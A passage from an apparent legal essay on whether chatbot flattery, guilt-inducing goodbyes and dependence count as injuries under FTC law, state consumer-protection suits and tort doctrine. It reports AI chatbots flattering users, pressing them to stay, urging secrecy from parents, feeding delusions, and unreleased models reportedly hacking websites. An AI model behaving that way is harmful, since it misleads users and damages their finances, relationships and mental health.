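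The FTC could reply that Amazon's customers were also free to finish the six clicks. The commissioners wrote that they would act against sellers who take advantage of an obstacle to free decision-making, and Ben's loneliness may be one. If the company's records showed that users routinely say goodbye and then stay, that would suggest that ordinary people find the messages hard to resist. Research on companion-app goodbyes offers some support for this. The argument is strongest for users the company knows to be dependent. It is weaker for Ben, because a single sad message is much easier to get past than Amazon's four pages.

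His case is stronger on whether the benefits outweigh the injury. The company would point to the comfort that the app gives lonely people, and perhaps argue that a companion who doesn't mind when you leave is a poor companion. But the FTC would weigh the benefits of the messages that make users feel guilty for leaving, rather than the benefits of the whole app. Replacing those messages with a friendly "good night" would keep nearly all the comfort and cost almost nothing to program.

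The difficulties are nearly reversed with sycophancy. The chatbot's company would say that Ana could have asked an accountant before she spent $20,000. The commissioners accepted in 1980 that consumers can avoid almost any injury by hiring experts, and that this is often too expensive to expect. But an hour of an accountant's time costs little compared with $20,000. Ana's best answer is that she had no reason to think she needed an accountant, because the praise looked like an independent opinion and she could not see that the chatbot praised nearly every plan. That answer gets weaker as people learn that chatbots flatter, unless the company's advertising encourages them to trust the chatbot's advice.

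The benefits of an agreeable chatbot are also harder to separate from the harm. Encouragement helps people who are learning to write or recovering from a setback, and a model trained to disagree more will sometimes discourage a good idea. The company could add that users prefer the agreeable version. The FTC's case would be strongest where a less flattering version already existed and worked just as well. OpenAI restored such a version within days in April 2025, so it could hardly have argued that the flattery was unavoidable.

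The FTC would also need evidence of how many people lose money as Ana did. Nobody knows the real rate, but if ten million users asked for business advice and one in 10,000 of them lost $20,000 because of flattery, the losses would total $20 million.

Carla's case fits the test worst. In 1980 the commissioners promised not to "second-guess the wisdom of particular consumer decisions", and spending two hours a night with a chatbot is such a decision unless the company interfered with it. Evidence that long use damages users' health would strengthen her case, because the commissioners accepted that unwarranted health risks can be substantial injuries. Without that evidence, the FTC would have to treat her lapsed friendships as an injury even though she says she is happier.

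### The FTC and chatbots

FTC staff warned about these practices early. A 2023 post on the agency's business blog told companies that manipulation can be unfair or deceptive when it makes people act "contrary to their intended goals", even if the company didn't intend that effect. Ben's case fits that description well, since he wanted to leave. In *Succor Borne Every Minute*, the agency's lawyer Atleson told companies not to use people's attachment to a chatbot to sell them more services. He also wrote that a chatbot should not plead, as the computer HAL 9000 does in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, with a user who tries to cancel. These posts show how staff read the law, but they aren't binding.

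In 2024 the FTC made an early attempt to apply unfairness to generative AI when it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of giving customers the means to flood the market with fake reviews. Two of the five commissioners dissented, including Andrew Ferguson, who became chairman in January 2025. The Trump administration later told the agency to review orders that "unduly burden AI innovation", according to Mondaq's *The FTC Enters New Chapter in Its Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled the Rytr order, partly because it thought the complaint did not establish a violation. The same commissioners would probably want firm evidence of injury before suing over flattery.

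Regulators have been more willing to investigate companion chatbots. In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test the safety of these chatbots and limit their effects on children and teenagers (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). In *Statement of Commissioner Mark R. Meador*, Meador (2025) described the suicide of a 16-year-old ChatGPT user, supported the study and called chatbots "products like any other". The inquiry is a market study rather than a prosecution. Such studies can take years, but the FTC may use the answers in later investigations (Claims Journal, 2025). Character Technologies has since entered bankruptcy proceedings.

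In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. Under it, a company may be deceiving consumers if it designs a system to pursue undisclosed aims that differ from what users reasonably expect. The agency was concerned with systems that pursue ideological aims, and singled out a Colorado law on discrimination by AI. But its reasoning could also cover a company that trains a chatbot to win approval or prolong conversations while advertising it as a source of good advice. On that reasoning, Ana might have been deceived, and the FTC would not have to prove that her loss was substantial or unavoidable.

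A company would have two good defenses. First, it could say that flattery is an unwanted side effect of training, since the FTC's proposal largely excuses errors that come from technical limitations (Inside Privacy, *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy*, 2026). That would be less convincing once the company knew about the problem and kept the model running. Second, it could say that there is no single accurate opinion of a business plan. Sayyed makes this point about marriage advice in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), and wants the policy limited to claims that can be checked. Sayyed also argues that if undisclosed steering is deceptive, the rule must apply whatever the hidden aim is. The rule would then cover flattery meant to increase engagement, provided the FTC had evidence that users expected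 something else.

Techdirt makes a more fundamental objection, that what the FTC calls steering is editing, which the First Amendment protects, and that the agency has not identified any deceived consumer. The second point is a fair criticism of the proposal, but a case about sycophancy could start with an identified victim like Ana.

The FTC's latest investigation focuses instead on AI safety. In October 2026, after reports that unreleased models had hacked websites, the agency sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil subpoenas of more than 50 pages each, asking about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other, unnamed AI companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding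 AI safety probe*). The marketing documents could matter for sycophancy because they would show what the companies promised about their chatbots' advice.

As of early December 2026, the FTC did not appear to have brought an unfairness case over chatbots that flatter users, make them feel guilty for leaving or foster dependence. State attorneys general have moved faster, and a group of them sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws on the day the FTC sent its subpoenas.

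## State consumer-protection suits against chatbot makers

Oregon sued OpenAI on 17 November 2026 for at least $2.035 billion. The state's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said that no specific incident in Oregon had led to the suit, according to OPB's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026). A private plaintiff would need to point to a specific incident to have a case. Rayfield was responding to incidents across the country and worried that the technology was outpacing consumer protection.

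By early December, at least twelve states had sued OpenAI, and Kentucky had sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI. The states cite flattery, simulated feelings and dependence, but mostly as evidence for other accusations.

### Why a state needs no injured plaintiff

State legislatures have banned unfair and deceptive business practices and authorised attorneys general to enforce the bans on the public's behalf. Such a case mainly concerns whether the company broke the law, not what any one person lost. In Florida the attorney general only has to determine that the suit serves the public interest. These suits are in state courts, so nobody has to show a concrete injury either.

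Florida can seek penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, meaning one where the company knew or should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive. If Ben's app broke the law each time it made him feel guilty for leaving, a judge could count those messages to calculate the penalty, without putting a dollar value on the evenings he spent using the app. A state that seeks restitution must still show losses, because restitution pays people back for what they lost.

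### Deception and unfairness

Florida's courts define a deceptive act as one "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances, to the consumer's detriment". The FTC used the same wording in its 1983 policy statement on deception, where "to the consumer's detriment" means that the claim must be material, or likely to affect what people choose, rather than that injury must be separately proved. The FTC assumes that misleading people on a material point harms them, because they would probably have chosen differently. Florida's statute requires judges to give great weight to the FTC's interpretations.

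If the state sues a company for telling parents that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, it must show that the claim would probably mislead a reasonable parent about something that matters in deciding whether to let a teenager use the chatbot. The state doesn't have to show that a child was harmed, but a parent suing for money under the same Florida statute would have to prove actual damages.

An unfairness claim normally requires substantial injury. A Florida appeals court applied the FTC's three-part test in *Porsche Cars v. Diamond* (2014). But the state's highest court had used an older formula in *PNR v. Beacon* (2003), under which a practice is unfair if it offends public policy and is "immoral, unethical, oppressive, unscrupulous or substantially injurious to consumers". Because of the "or", a judge who followed that wording could find a chatbot's guilt trip unfair because it is unscrupulous,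 without finding a substantial injury. The FTC dropped that approach in 1980. Florida relies on both versions in its suit against OpenAI, presumably so it can fall back on one if the judge rejects the other.

### The letter of December 2025

Sycophancy was central to the states' complaints before most of the suits were filed. On 9 December 2025 the Attorneys General of 42 states and territories wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Character Technologies and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". They defined sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval, and used OpenAI's own list of what had gone wrong with GPT-4o. They defined delusional output much more broadly, as anything false or likely to mislead, which includes ordinary factual errors and output that makes the chatbot seem human.

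The letter describes both kinds of output as dark patterns that "subvert or impair people's autonomy", which comes close to treating manipulation as a harm in itself. But the injuries it lists are deaths, poisonings, domestic violence, hospital stays for psychosis, and other delusional episodes. It includes no case in which someone only lost money on a bad idea or drifted away from friends.

The attorneys general made sixteen demands and asked for commitments by 16 January 2026. They wanted companies to:

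- test models for harmful sycophancy before release, and recall them if they could not fix the problem
- keep a warning permanently on the screen where people type
- separate decisions about safety from decisions about revenue
- let outside auditors examine the models
- publish statistics on complaints about sycophancy
- tell users promptly if they had received potentially harmful flattery

The last demand would have helped Ana if the notice had reached her before she spent her savings. The complaint statistics would help people estimate how common cases like hers are.

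The letter has no legal force, and the attorneys general wrote only that companies "may" be breaking the law. Its main legal value is probably as notice, because a company that received it can't easily claim later that it had no reason to know about the problem. That matters for penalties that depend on wilfulness. The Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children* lists the signatories, including the attorneys general of eight of the thirteen states that have now sued.

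On 12 June 2026, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of another coalition of 42 states. The coalition wants details of ChatGPT's sycophancy and of how OpenAI keeps users engaged (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). OpenAI says it is cooperating (ConsumerAffairs, *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*). The subpoena could produce evidence that outsiders have lacked, such as internal comparisons of flattering and less flattering models.

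### Florida's complaint

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and it also sued the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contains ten legal claims based on the same facts. Four fall under the state's consumer-protection act, and the others include negligence, defective design, fraud and public nuisance.

The attorney general claims that three groups of harms meet the unfairness test. The first is harm from unreliable answers, such as invented court cases and wrong tax advice. The second is threats to safety, mainly suicide and violence, but also teenagers' unhealthy attachment to chatbots. The third covers flattery, imitation of human feeling and the loss of critical thinking. For each group, he asserts that the harm is substantial, that it outweighs ChatGPT's benefits and that the public cannot reasonably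 avoid it.

Flattery and dependence are much less equal in the counts themselves.

| Alleged feature or harm | Counts that mention it |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | None by name |
| Imitation of human feeling | Unfairness, unconscionability, deception |
| Compulsive use or addiction | Unfairness, unconscionability, deception, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud, public nuisance |
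| Loss of critical thinking ("cognitive decline") | Unconscionability, deception, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraud, public nuisance |

Florida's complaint raises sycophancy only in its factual allegations, which every count incorporates. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI designed sycophancy to "manipulate users into deeper and deeper conversations", which supply training data and sell subscriptions. But the December letter, which he had signed, described the same behaviour as unintended by developers. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update is closer to the letter than to the complaint. Florida may not need to prove intent for its unfairness claim, but it will probably have to support the accusation that OpenAI designed sycophancy to manipulate users if it wants a jury to punish the company.

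His main example of sycophancy is Allan Brooks, whom ChatGPT convinced over several weeks that he had made a mathematical discovery that could break modern cryptography. A former OpenAI safety researcher found in the logs that the chatbot had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. ChatGPT also told him that he needed the paid version to continue his work, and he bought it. The subscription is a small but definite financial loss traceable to flattery, which is rare. However, Brooks is Canadian, so his loss is not one that Florida has to prove.

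As evidence of addiction, the attorney general relies partly on a study of teenagers' Reddit posts by Namvarpour and colleagues (2026), who found all six signs they associate with behavioural addiction. He also cites a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues (2025), in which heavier users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more emotionally dependent. They chose to use it more, so some of them may already have been lonely. As evidence of the loss of critical thinking, he cites recordings of brain activity by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) and a survey of office workers by Lee and colleagues (2025), among other research.

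The complaint goes beyond this evidence in places. In the passage on critical thinking, for example, the attorney general reports that excessive reliance on AI "may contribute" to cognitive decline, but a few pages later he alleges that ChatGPT "is destroying users' ability to learn". He does not estimate how many Floridians have become dependent or lost any ability.

His argument on the rest of the unfairness test is also thin. He compares the harms with the benefits of using ChatGPT at all, rather than with the benefits of its flattery alone. Because ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, it is hard to show that the harms outweigh those benefits. He also argues that people can't avoid the dangers because OpenAI doesn't tell the public about them, which suggests that a prominent warning might defeat the claim.

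Several of the counts mention addiction only in children or teenagers. An adult like Carla would have to rely mainly on the unfairness count, which refers to features that promote "compulsive, prolonged, and unhealthy use" by anyone.

### What the other states put first

Kentucky's suit, filed early in 2026, was the first by a state over an AI chatbot, and it gives the most prominence to emotional attachment. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026), by lawyers at a firm that advises companies on such investigations, summarises the case. Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's human-like design makes users attached to its characters and makes it harder to tell simulated relationships from real ones. But the resulting harms it alleges are sexualised conversations with minors, worsening mental health and the suicides of two children, aged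 13 and 14. It also accuses the company, Character Technologies, of misleading parents about safety. Kentucky wants an injunction, civil penalties and the company's profits. Character Technologies' bankruptcy generally doesn't stop a state from seeking an order against it, but it makes money much harder to collect.

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own courts. The states share lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. All eight complaints lead with the accusation that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not, and they emphasise what the company told parents. Their examples are mostly physical harms or conduct that can lead to them, such as encouraging suicide and paranoia or giving dangerous medical advice, but they also include bad tax advice and weaker critical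 thinking. The states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to build dependency.

The differences among the eight are mostly in what they add to this shared core:

- Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling parents or friends what they have told it.
- Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, which are AI systems that act on their own.
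- Montana adds claims under its privacy law.
- Idaho warns of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse", in a passage that Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) quotes.

Arizona's allegation is the most relevant to Carla, because a chatbot that tells a user to keep secrets from her friends acts to displace them. The allegation would help her only if her own chatbot had done the same.

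Texas sued OpenAI and Altman on 23 October, accusing them of releasing a chatbot that often gives harmful advice and is "addictive to children", according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. Texas therefore emphasizes dependence more than the eight states do, though only for children. In November, California accused OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims and developing models that could endanger the public, and called the company a public nuisance (Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026)). Oregon's case is mainly about whether ChatGPT is safe for children.

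The shift since the December letter probably happened because a false promise of safety is easier to prove than harm from flattery, and because jurors are likely to care more about a teenager's death than about an adult being praised too much.

### OpenAI's response and the first ruling

OpenAI responds that it has built protections many competitors lack. It points to its break reminders and to ChatGPT for Teens, which it introduced in August 2026 with parental controls and stronger safeguards. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company conceded that "no system can be perfect" and asked states for industry-wide rules. Oregon replies that users can easily bypass the new safeguards and that the teen version failed to alert parents when a young user asked about suicide or eating disorders.

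OpenAI is defending private suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University by arguing that ChatGPT is not a product, and that a chatbot's maker is not liable when criminals misuse factual information (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If Florida's state courts agreed that ChatGPT is not a product, the attorney general would probably lose his claims for defective design and failure to warn, which depend on product-liability law. His deception claim would survive, because the consumer-protection act covers services as well as goods. He argues that the act also covers free services that people receive in exchange for their data, which would include Ben's app.

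OpenAI tried to keep Florida's case away from a state jury, but a federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The attorney general had prepared for that dispute by stating in the complaint that he was making no federal claims. Even his count about children's data relies on Florida's statute, though it borrows the standards of a federal privacy law. The ruling decided which court should hear the case and did not address the question of injury.

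On 28 September Florida asked for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). No court appears to have ruled on the request by early December, or to have decided in any of the state suits whether flattery or dependence is a substantial injury.

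### The Meta precedent

The states are following a strategy that worked against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. New Mexico sued the company under its consumer-protection law, accusing it of misleading the public about how safe its platforms were for children. In 2026 a jury returned a $375 million verdict, without any family having to prove its losses. New Mexico's law allows penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, so the verdict implies at least 75,000 violations.

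A later order raised the total. *Eight States Sue OpenAI* reports that this strategy has won $942 million from Meta. That figure probably refers to New Mexico's case, because the settlement with other states was far larger. Meta agreed in that settlement, in August 2026, to pay $18 billion and add stronger child-safety measures. The settlement ended a trial over teenagers' addiction to social media and resolved the claims of nearly every state.

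The verdict shows that a jury will punish a technology company for false assurances about safety. Later courts get no ruling from the settlement on whether addiction to an app is an injury, only an indication of how much a company will pay to avoid the risk of such a verdict. If OpenAI also settles, it could pay billions and the question would remain unresolved.

### Whether these suits can settle the question of injury

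A sceptic could say that deception suits punish a company for its marketing, not for how its chatbot behaves. If OpenAI dropped its safety claims and put a notice on every screen saying that ChatGPT flatters people and may be habit-forming, deception claims over later conversations would become very hard to win, even though the chatbot would behave the same way. One order Florida wants, a ban on misrepresenting the risks or failing to warn of them, might achieve little more than that notice.

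But a state can't prove that "safe" is false without evidence that the product is dangerous. It would therefore have to present research on loneliness and dependence to a jury and show that chatbots can cause these harms, even if it never traced one to a particular user. However, the jury could find the safety claims false because of the suicides alone. Unless the judge asked the jurors to decide each alleged danger separately, nobody would know whether they had also found flattery dangerous.

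Some of the claims don't depend on advertising. The unfairness counts require a decision about injury unless the court uses the older formula. Public nuisance is broader. The Florida attorney general defines it as any annoyance to the community or harm to public health, which would easily cover large numbers of small losses but also many ordinary businesses. Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar theory in 2021, when it threw out an opioid judgment against the drug company Johnson & Johnson because public nuisance law did not extend to selling lawful products.

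Florida also makes an unusual argument that would cover the conversations themselves. It treats ChatGPT's emotional language, and even its use of "I", as false statements by OpenAI. If a court accepted that a chatbot's words are its maker's statements, the app's "I'll miss you" could be deceptive even if Ben lost nothing. The company would answer that a reasonable adult knows software doesn't miss anyone. Florida argues that some users who know they are talking to a machine still believe it is aware, but the state would need evidence that reasonable people make that mistake.

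Ana's case fits a deception claim better. OpenAI's advertising has shown ChatGPT helping a family grow a tamale business, including with prices, and Altman promoted GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket". A state could argue that such promises lead reasonable people to trust the chatbot's opinion of a business plan, even though it praises nearly every plan. The state could win penalties without proving that anyone lost $20,000. Ana would receive nothing from the suit unless the state also won restitution and showed that the deception caused her loss.

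In Carla's case, the state would claim that the company hid a risk of dependence. Her contentment would be less of an obstacle than in a private suit, because the test is what would matter to a reasonable consumer. Many people would want to know that a chatbot might crowd out their friends. The state would still have to prove that the risk is real for adults, but much of Florida's evidence on addiction concerns teenagers.

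## Tort claims for mental distress and financial loss without physical injury

A state could win its case against a chatbot company without Ana getting back any of her $20,000, so she would probably have to sue for it herself. Her claim would fall under tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. Courts readily award damages for bodily injuries, but they are much more cautious about distress and lost money without bodily injury or property damage.

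### Why bodily injury comes first

Tort law compensates fear and lost income mostly when they accompany a bodily injury. A careless driver who breaks a pedestrian's leg owes her the hospital bill, her lost wages and a sum for her pain and fear. If he narrowly misses her and she has nightmares for a month, she may get nothing. If he hits a bridge instead and the city closes it for a week, the shops on the far side that lose customers will almost certainly get nothing.

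*Mitchell v. Rochester Railway* (1896) shows how strict this rule once was. Annie Mitchell was waiting for a streetcar when a team of horses came so close that she stood between their heads. She fainted and later miscarried. New York's highest court rejected her claim because no horse had touched her. The judges feared a flood of lawsuits over injuries that people could easily fake.

The same court abandoned the rule in *Battalla v. State* (1961), pointing out that people can fake an injury as easily after a slight bump as after no contact at all. It also thought courts should hear genuine claims even if there are many. Chatbot users have an advantage over Mitchell because a saved conversation shows exactly what the chatbot wrote, though it doesn't show how the user felt.

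A better reason for caution is that a small mistake can cause losses far out of proportion to the fault. OpenAI had 500 million weekly users when it released the flattering GPT-4o update. If each of them could claim $100 for distress, the company would owe $50 billion for an error it began to correct within days. But the company also profits from having so many users, and courts can limit its liability by requiring serious distress instead of refusing every claim.

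### A bodily change that was not damage

Even a measurable change in someone's body may not count as damage. In the English case *Rothwell v. Chemical & Insulating* (2007), employers had carelessly exposed men to asbestos, and the men developed pleural plaques, patches of thickened tissue on the membrane around the lungs. Plaques rarely cause symptoms and do not turn into anything worse, but they often frighten the people who have them because they show past exposure to asbestos. English judges had been awarding modest sums for plaques for about twenty years.

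The House of Lords ended this practice. Lord Hoffmann explained that damage means "being worse off, physically or economically", and that plaques a man never notices do not make him worse off in either way. The judges also rejected the men's argument that the plaques, their anxiety and the risk of future disease together amounted to damage, even if none was enough by itself. One of the men had developed depression from worry. English law treats psychiatric illness as a personal injury, but he lost because his employer could not have foreseen that a reasonably resilient person would fall ill on learning of a risk.

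Florida's complaint against OpenAI cites recordings of brain activity in people who used ChatGPT. Under Lord Hoffmann's definition, unusual brain activity would count as damage only if it left the person able to do less or feeling worse. The plaques case is also discouraging for Carla if she wants to add together her lapsed friendships and the risk that she will become lonely later. American courts don't have to follow it, and legislatures can change such rules, as Scotland's parliament did in 2009 when it made plaques a ground for compensation again.

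### Claims for distress alone

The tort of intentional infliction of emotional distress does not require bodily injury. The plaintiff must show that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly, that the conduct was extreme and outrageous, and that it caused severe distress. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, reserves the tort for conduct "beyond all possible bounds of decency", so insults and petty unkindness do not qualify.

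California's highest court recognised a claim for mental distress without requiring physical injury in *State Rubbish Collectors v. Siliznoff* (1952). A trade association had threatened to beat up a young rubbish collector and destroy his truck unless he paid for a customer he had taken from one of its members. He was so frightened that he vomited and missed several days of work. Justice Traynor argued that jurors are better at judging whether outrageous conduct would distress someone than whether the distress caused a physical illness.

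Ben's twinge of guilt is nowhere near severe distress, and most judges would find the app's sad goodbyes tasteless rather than outrageous. He would have a somewhat better case if the company knew he was unusually fragile, because the *Restatement* treats deliberate exploitation of a known weakness as a possible ground for outrage. But the company might argue that it didn't know this about Ben, even if its software had stored his confession.

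Whether people can recover damages for carelessly caused distress alone depends heavily on the state. In *R.J. v. Humana* (1995), an alleged misdiagnosis led a man to wrongly believe for more than a year that he had HIV. Florida's highest court held that he could not recover for his distress without a bodily injury, such as one from unnecessary treatment. California's highest court had taken the opposite view in *Molien v. Kaiser* (1980). A doctor had wrongly told a woman that she had syphilis and should tell her husband, and the marriage broke down. The court let the husband sue for serious emotional distress, reasoning that requiring a physical injury encourages plaintiffs to exaggerate their symptoms.

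California has since limited such claims to cases where the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, such as one arising from their relationship. The *Restatement* similarly allows recovery in relationships where carelessness is especially likely to cause serious emotional harm. A companion app seems a good candidate, since its maker sells it as a source of emotional support. But the distress must be serious, which would rule out Ben's claim and probably Carla's.

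### Lost money

A separate restriction, the economic loss rule, generally prevents people from suing in negligence over purely financial losses. In 2015 a gas well near Los Angeles began leaking and continued for almost four months. Thousands of residents moved out, and local businesses sued over the customers they lost. The California Supreme Court rejected their claims in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019). The businesses' suppliers and employees would have lost money too, and the court saw no sensible way to limit who could sue.

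This reason applies only weakly to Ana, because the chatbot gave its opinion directly to her and she relied on it. If her landlord also lost money when her business failed, a court could compensate her and still reject his claim.

Another version of the rule applies to defective products. A manufacturer is strictly liable, that is, liable even if it took reasonable care, when a defect injures a person or damages other property, but not when the product merely fails to meet the buyer's expectations. In *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty turbines on supertankers had damaged only themselves, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that such disputes belong in contract law, where the parties can agree in advance who bears the loss.

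That makes sense for companies that negotiate over turbines, but chatbot users don't negotiate their terms. According to the Tech Justice Law Project's complaint in *Brooks v. OpenAI*, one of the suits discussed below, OpenAI's terms limit its total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user paid, and require private arbitration. The complaint argues that these terms are invalid because the sign-up page makes them easy to miss. If a court upheld them, Ana's contract claim would be worth at most $100, unless she had paid OpenAI more.

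Fraud and negligent misrepresentation are the main ways around the economic loss rule. Negligent misrepresentation covers a business that carelessly supplies false information to guide someone's transactions, if that person justifiably relies on it. But courts usually require a false statement of fact, and the chatbot gave Ana an opinion of her plan. Courts sometimes make an exception for people who claim special expertise. Altman's promise of "Ph.D. level experts" would help Ana argue for that exception if she had heard it before she invested.

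### The Garcia case

Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, began using Character.AI in April 2023, when he was 14. She alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months and fell in love with a chatbot that imitated a *Game of Thrones* character. He withdrew from his family and left his basketball team. In February 2024 he died by suicide, moments after the chatbot asked him to come home to it.

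Garcia sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had supplied technology to the company. They asked the court to dismiss the case before any evidence was available, so Judge Anne Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true. In the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), she let almost everything proceed:

- product liability, including failure to warn
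- negligence, including a claim based on a Florida law against simulating sexual activity online with a minor
- wrongful death
- deceptive and unfair trade practices, because characters insisted that they were real people
- unjust enrichment, over Sewell's subscription fees and personal data

Intentional infliction of emotional distress was the only claim that failed. Conway wrote that in Florida outrageous conduct typically involves offensive physical contact, whereas everything between Sewell and the chatbot had happened through a screen. She added that the conduct was aimed at Sewell and that his mother had not been present. Users suing over their own distress would avoid this second problem, but nearly all of their claims would still fail because a chatbot cannot touch anyone.

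The law professor Eric Goldman criticised most of the ruling but wished that Conway had explained more fully why the conduct was not outrageous (*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*). If sexual role-play with a 14-year-old doesn't count as outrageous, a claim over Ben's guilt-inducing messages has no realistic chance before the same judge.

The unjust enrichment claim is more promising for Ben because it depends on what the company gained rather than on what he suffered. Conway was not ready to hold that access to the app was adequate compensation for Sewell's data, which the company allegedly used to keep his attention. Ben pays no money, but he too supplies data. Goldman objects that almost every company keeps customer data and uses it to win repeat business. That objection is serious, and even if it fails, Ben's share of the company's gain might be tiny.

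The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The ruling is therefore one trial judge's view of untested allegations. It also does little to resolve whether mental harm alone is enough for a product-liability claim, because Sewell's death was a bodily injury.

### Defects, ideas and free speech

Courts generally refuse to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on an encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the information in the book was not a product and that the publisher had no duty to check it. Since people with such severe injuries could not recover, Ana is unlikely to recover by calling bad advice a defective product.

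Conway dealt with this problem by separating the app from what it expressed. She treated Character.AI as a product only to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app. The alleged design defects included the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and the programming of characters to use human mannerisms. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of such defects. She relied partly on a Florida decision that treated the Lyft app as a product in a case where it had allegedly distracted a driver who hit someone.

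Goldman calls this distinction illusory, because nobody can describe an app's defects without describing what the app does. He is right about some features, such as human mannerisms, which are part of the chatbot's wording, but not about a missing age check, which has nothing to do with the content of a conversation. Sycophancy falls in between. Ana could point to the reward signal that made GPT-4o flatter its users, but the harm would still reach her through the words "great idea". Similarly, Ben could argue that how the app reacts when he leaves is a design choice, but the company would call the message itself expression.

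The First Amendment limits tort claims over words even when the words cause real pain. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out a jury's award to a father whose son's military funeral had drawn picketers with hateful signs, because the signs addressed public issues. Character Technologies argued that its users had a right to receive what its chatbots wrote. Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. She doubted that a language model's words reflected a human's expressive choice. FIRE, a free-speech organisation, filed a brief against this part of the ruling, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticised it. Goldman thinks words strung together are obviously speech, and cites an Illinois ruling in which the judge thought that calling the game platform Roblox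 "addictive" was just another way of calling it engaging.

The critics probably have the better argument that chatbot output is speech, but that would not make companies immune. The First Amendment does not protect fraud, for instance. A First Amendment defence is strongest against claims over opinions, such as praise for Ana's plan, and weakest against claims over false statements of fact or features unrelated to content. Goldman also argued that courts could not penalise companies for lacking age checks, because the government could not require them. That argument weakened in June 2025, when the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites.

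### Brooks, Irwin and Madden

In California, one judge can manage similar suits from different counties. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy approved this arrangement for 12 suits against OpenAI and paused them until a judge could take charge (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Superior Court of California, 2026). OpenAI supported the request. Murphy did not address in the order whether any of the claims were valid.

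Several of the suits concern deaths, but Allan Brooks, Jacob Irwin and Hannah Madden are suing over their own losses. None of the three has yet proved their account at trial.

Brooks, the Canadian whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough, alleges that he spent more than 300 hours on it in 21 days. He asked ChatGPT more than 50 times whether the discovery was real, and each time it reassured him. At its urging, he warned the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police about the discovery's dangers. He stopped believing in the discovery after Google's chatbot Gemini put the chance that it was true at close to zero. He does not allege that he needed hospital treatment.

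Irwin, a cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, alleges that ChatGPT persuaded him he had found a way to travel faster than light. The Tech Justice Law Project's *Irwin v. OpenAI* describes 1,460 messages in 48 hours, followed by several stays in psychiatric hospitals. He had no psychiatric history, and a psychiatrist diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions".

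Madden worked at a technology company. According to *Madden v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, a summary by her lawyers at Tech Justice Law, ChatGPT convinced her that she was not human, pushed her to quit her job, and encouraged her to run up debts that "divine forces" would supposedly wipe out.

| Alleged loss | Who alleges it | How tort law usually treats it |
|---|---|---|
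| Psychiatric hospital care | Irwin (63 days), Madden (involuntary commitment) | Recoverable if the court accepts the illness as a personal injury |
| Work and income | Brooks (poor performance, damaged career), Irwin (probable retraining), Madden (quit her job) | Recoverable if it follows from a personal injury, but usually not in negligence otherwise |
| Savings and property | Brooks (subscription fees), Irwin (loss of his home), Madden (overdraft and credit card debt) | The same as for income, though consumer law may cover the fees |
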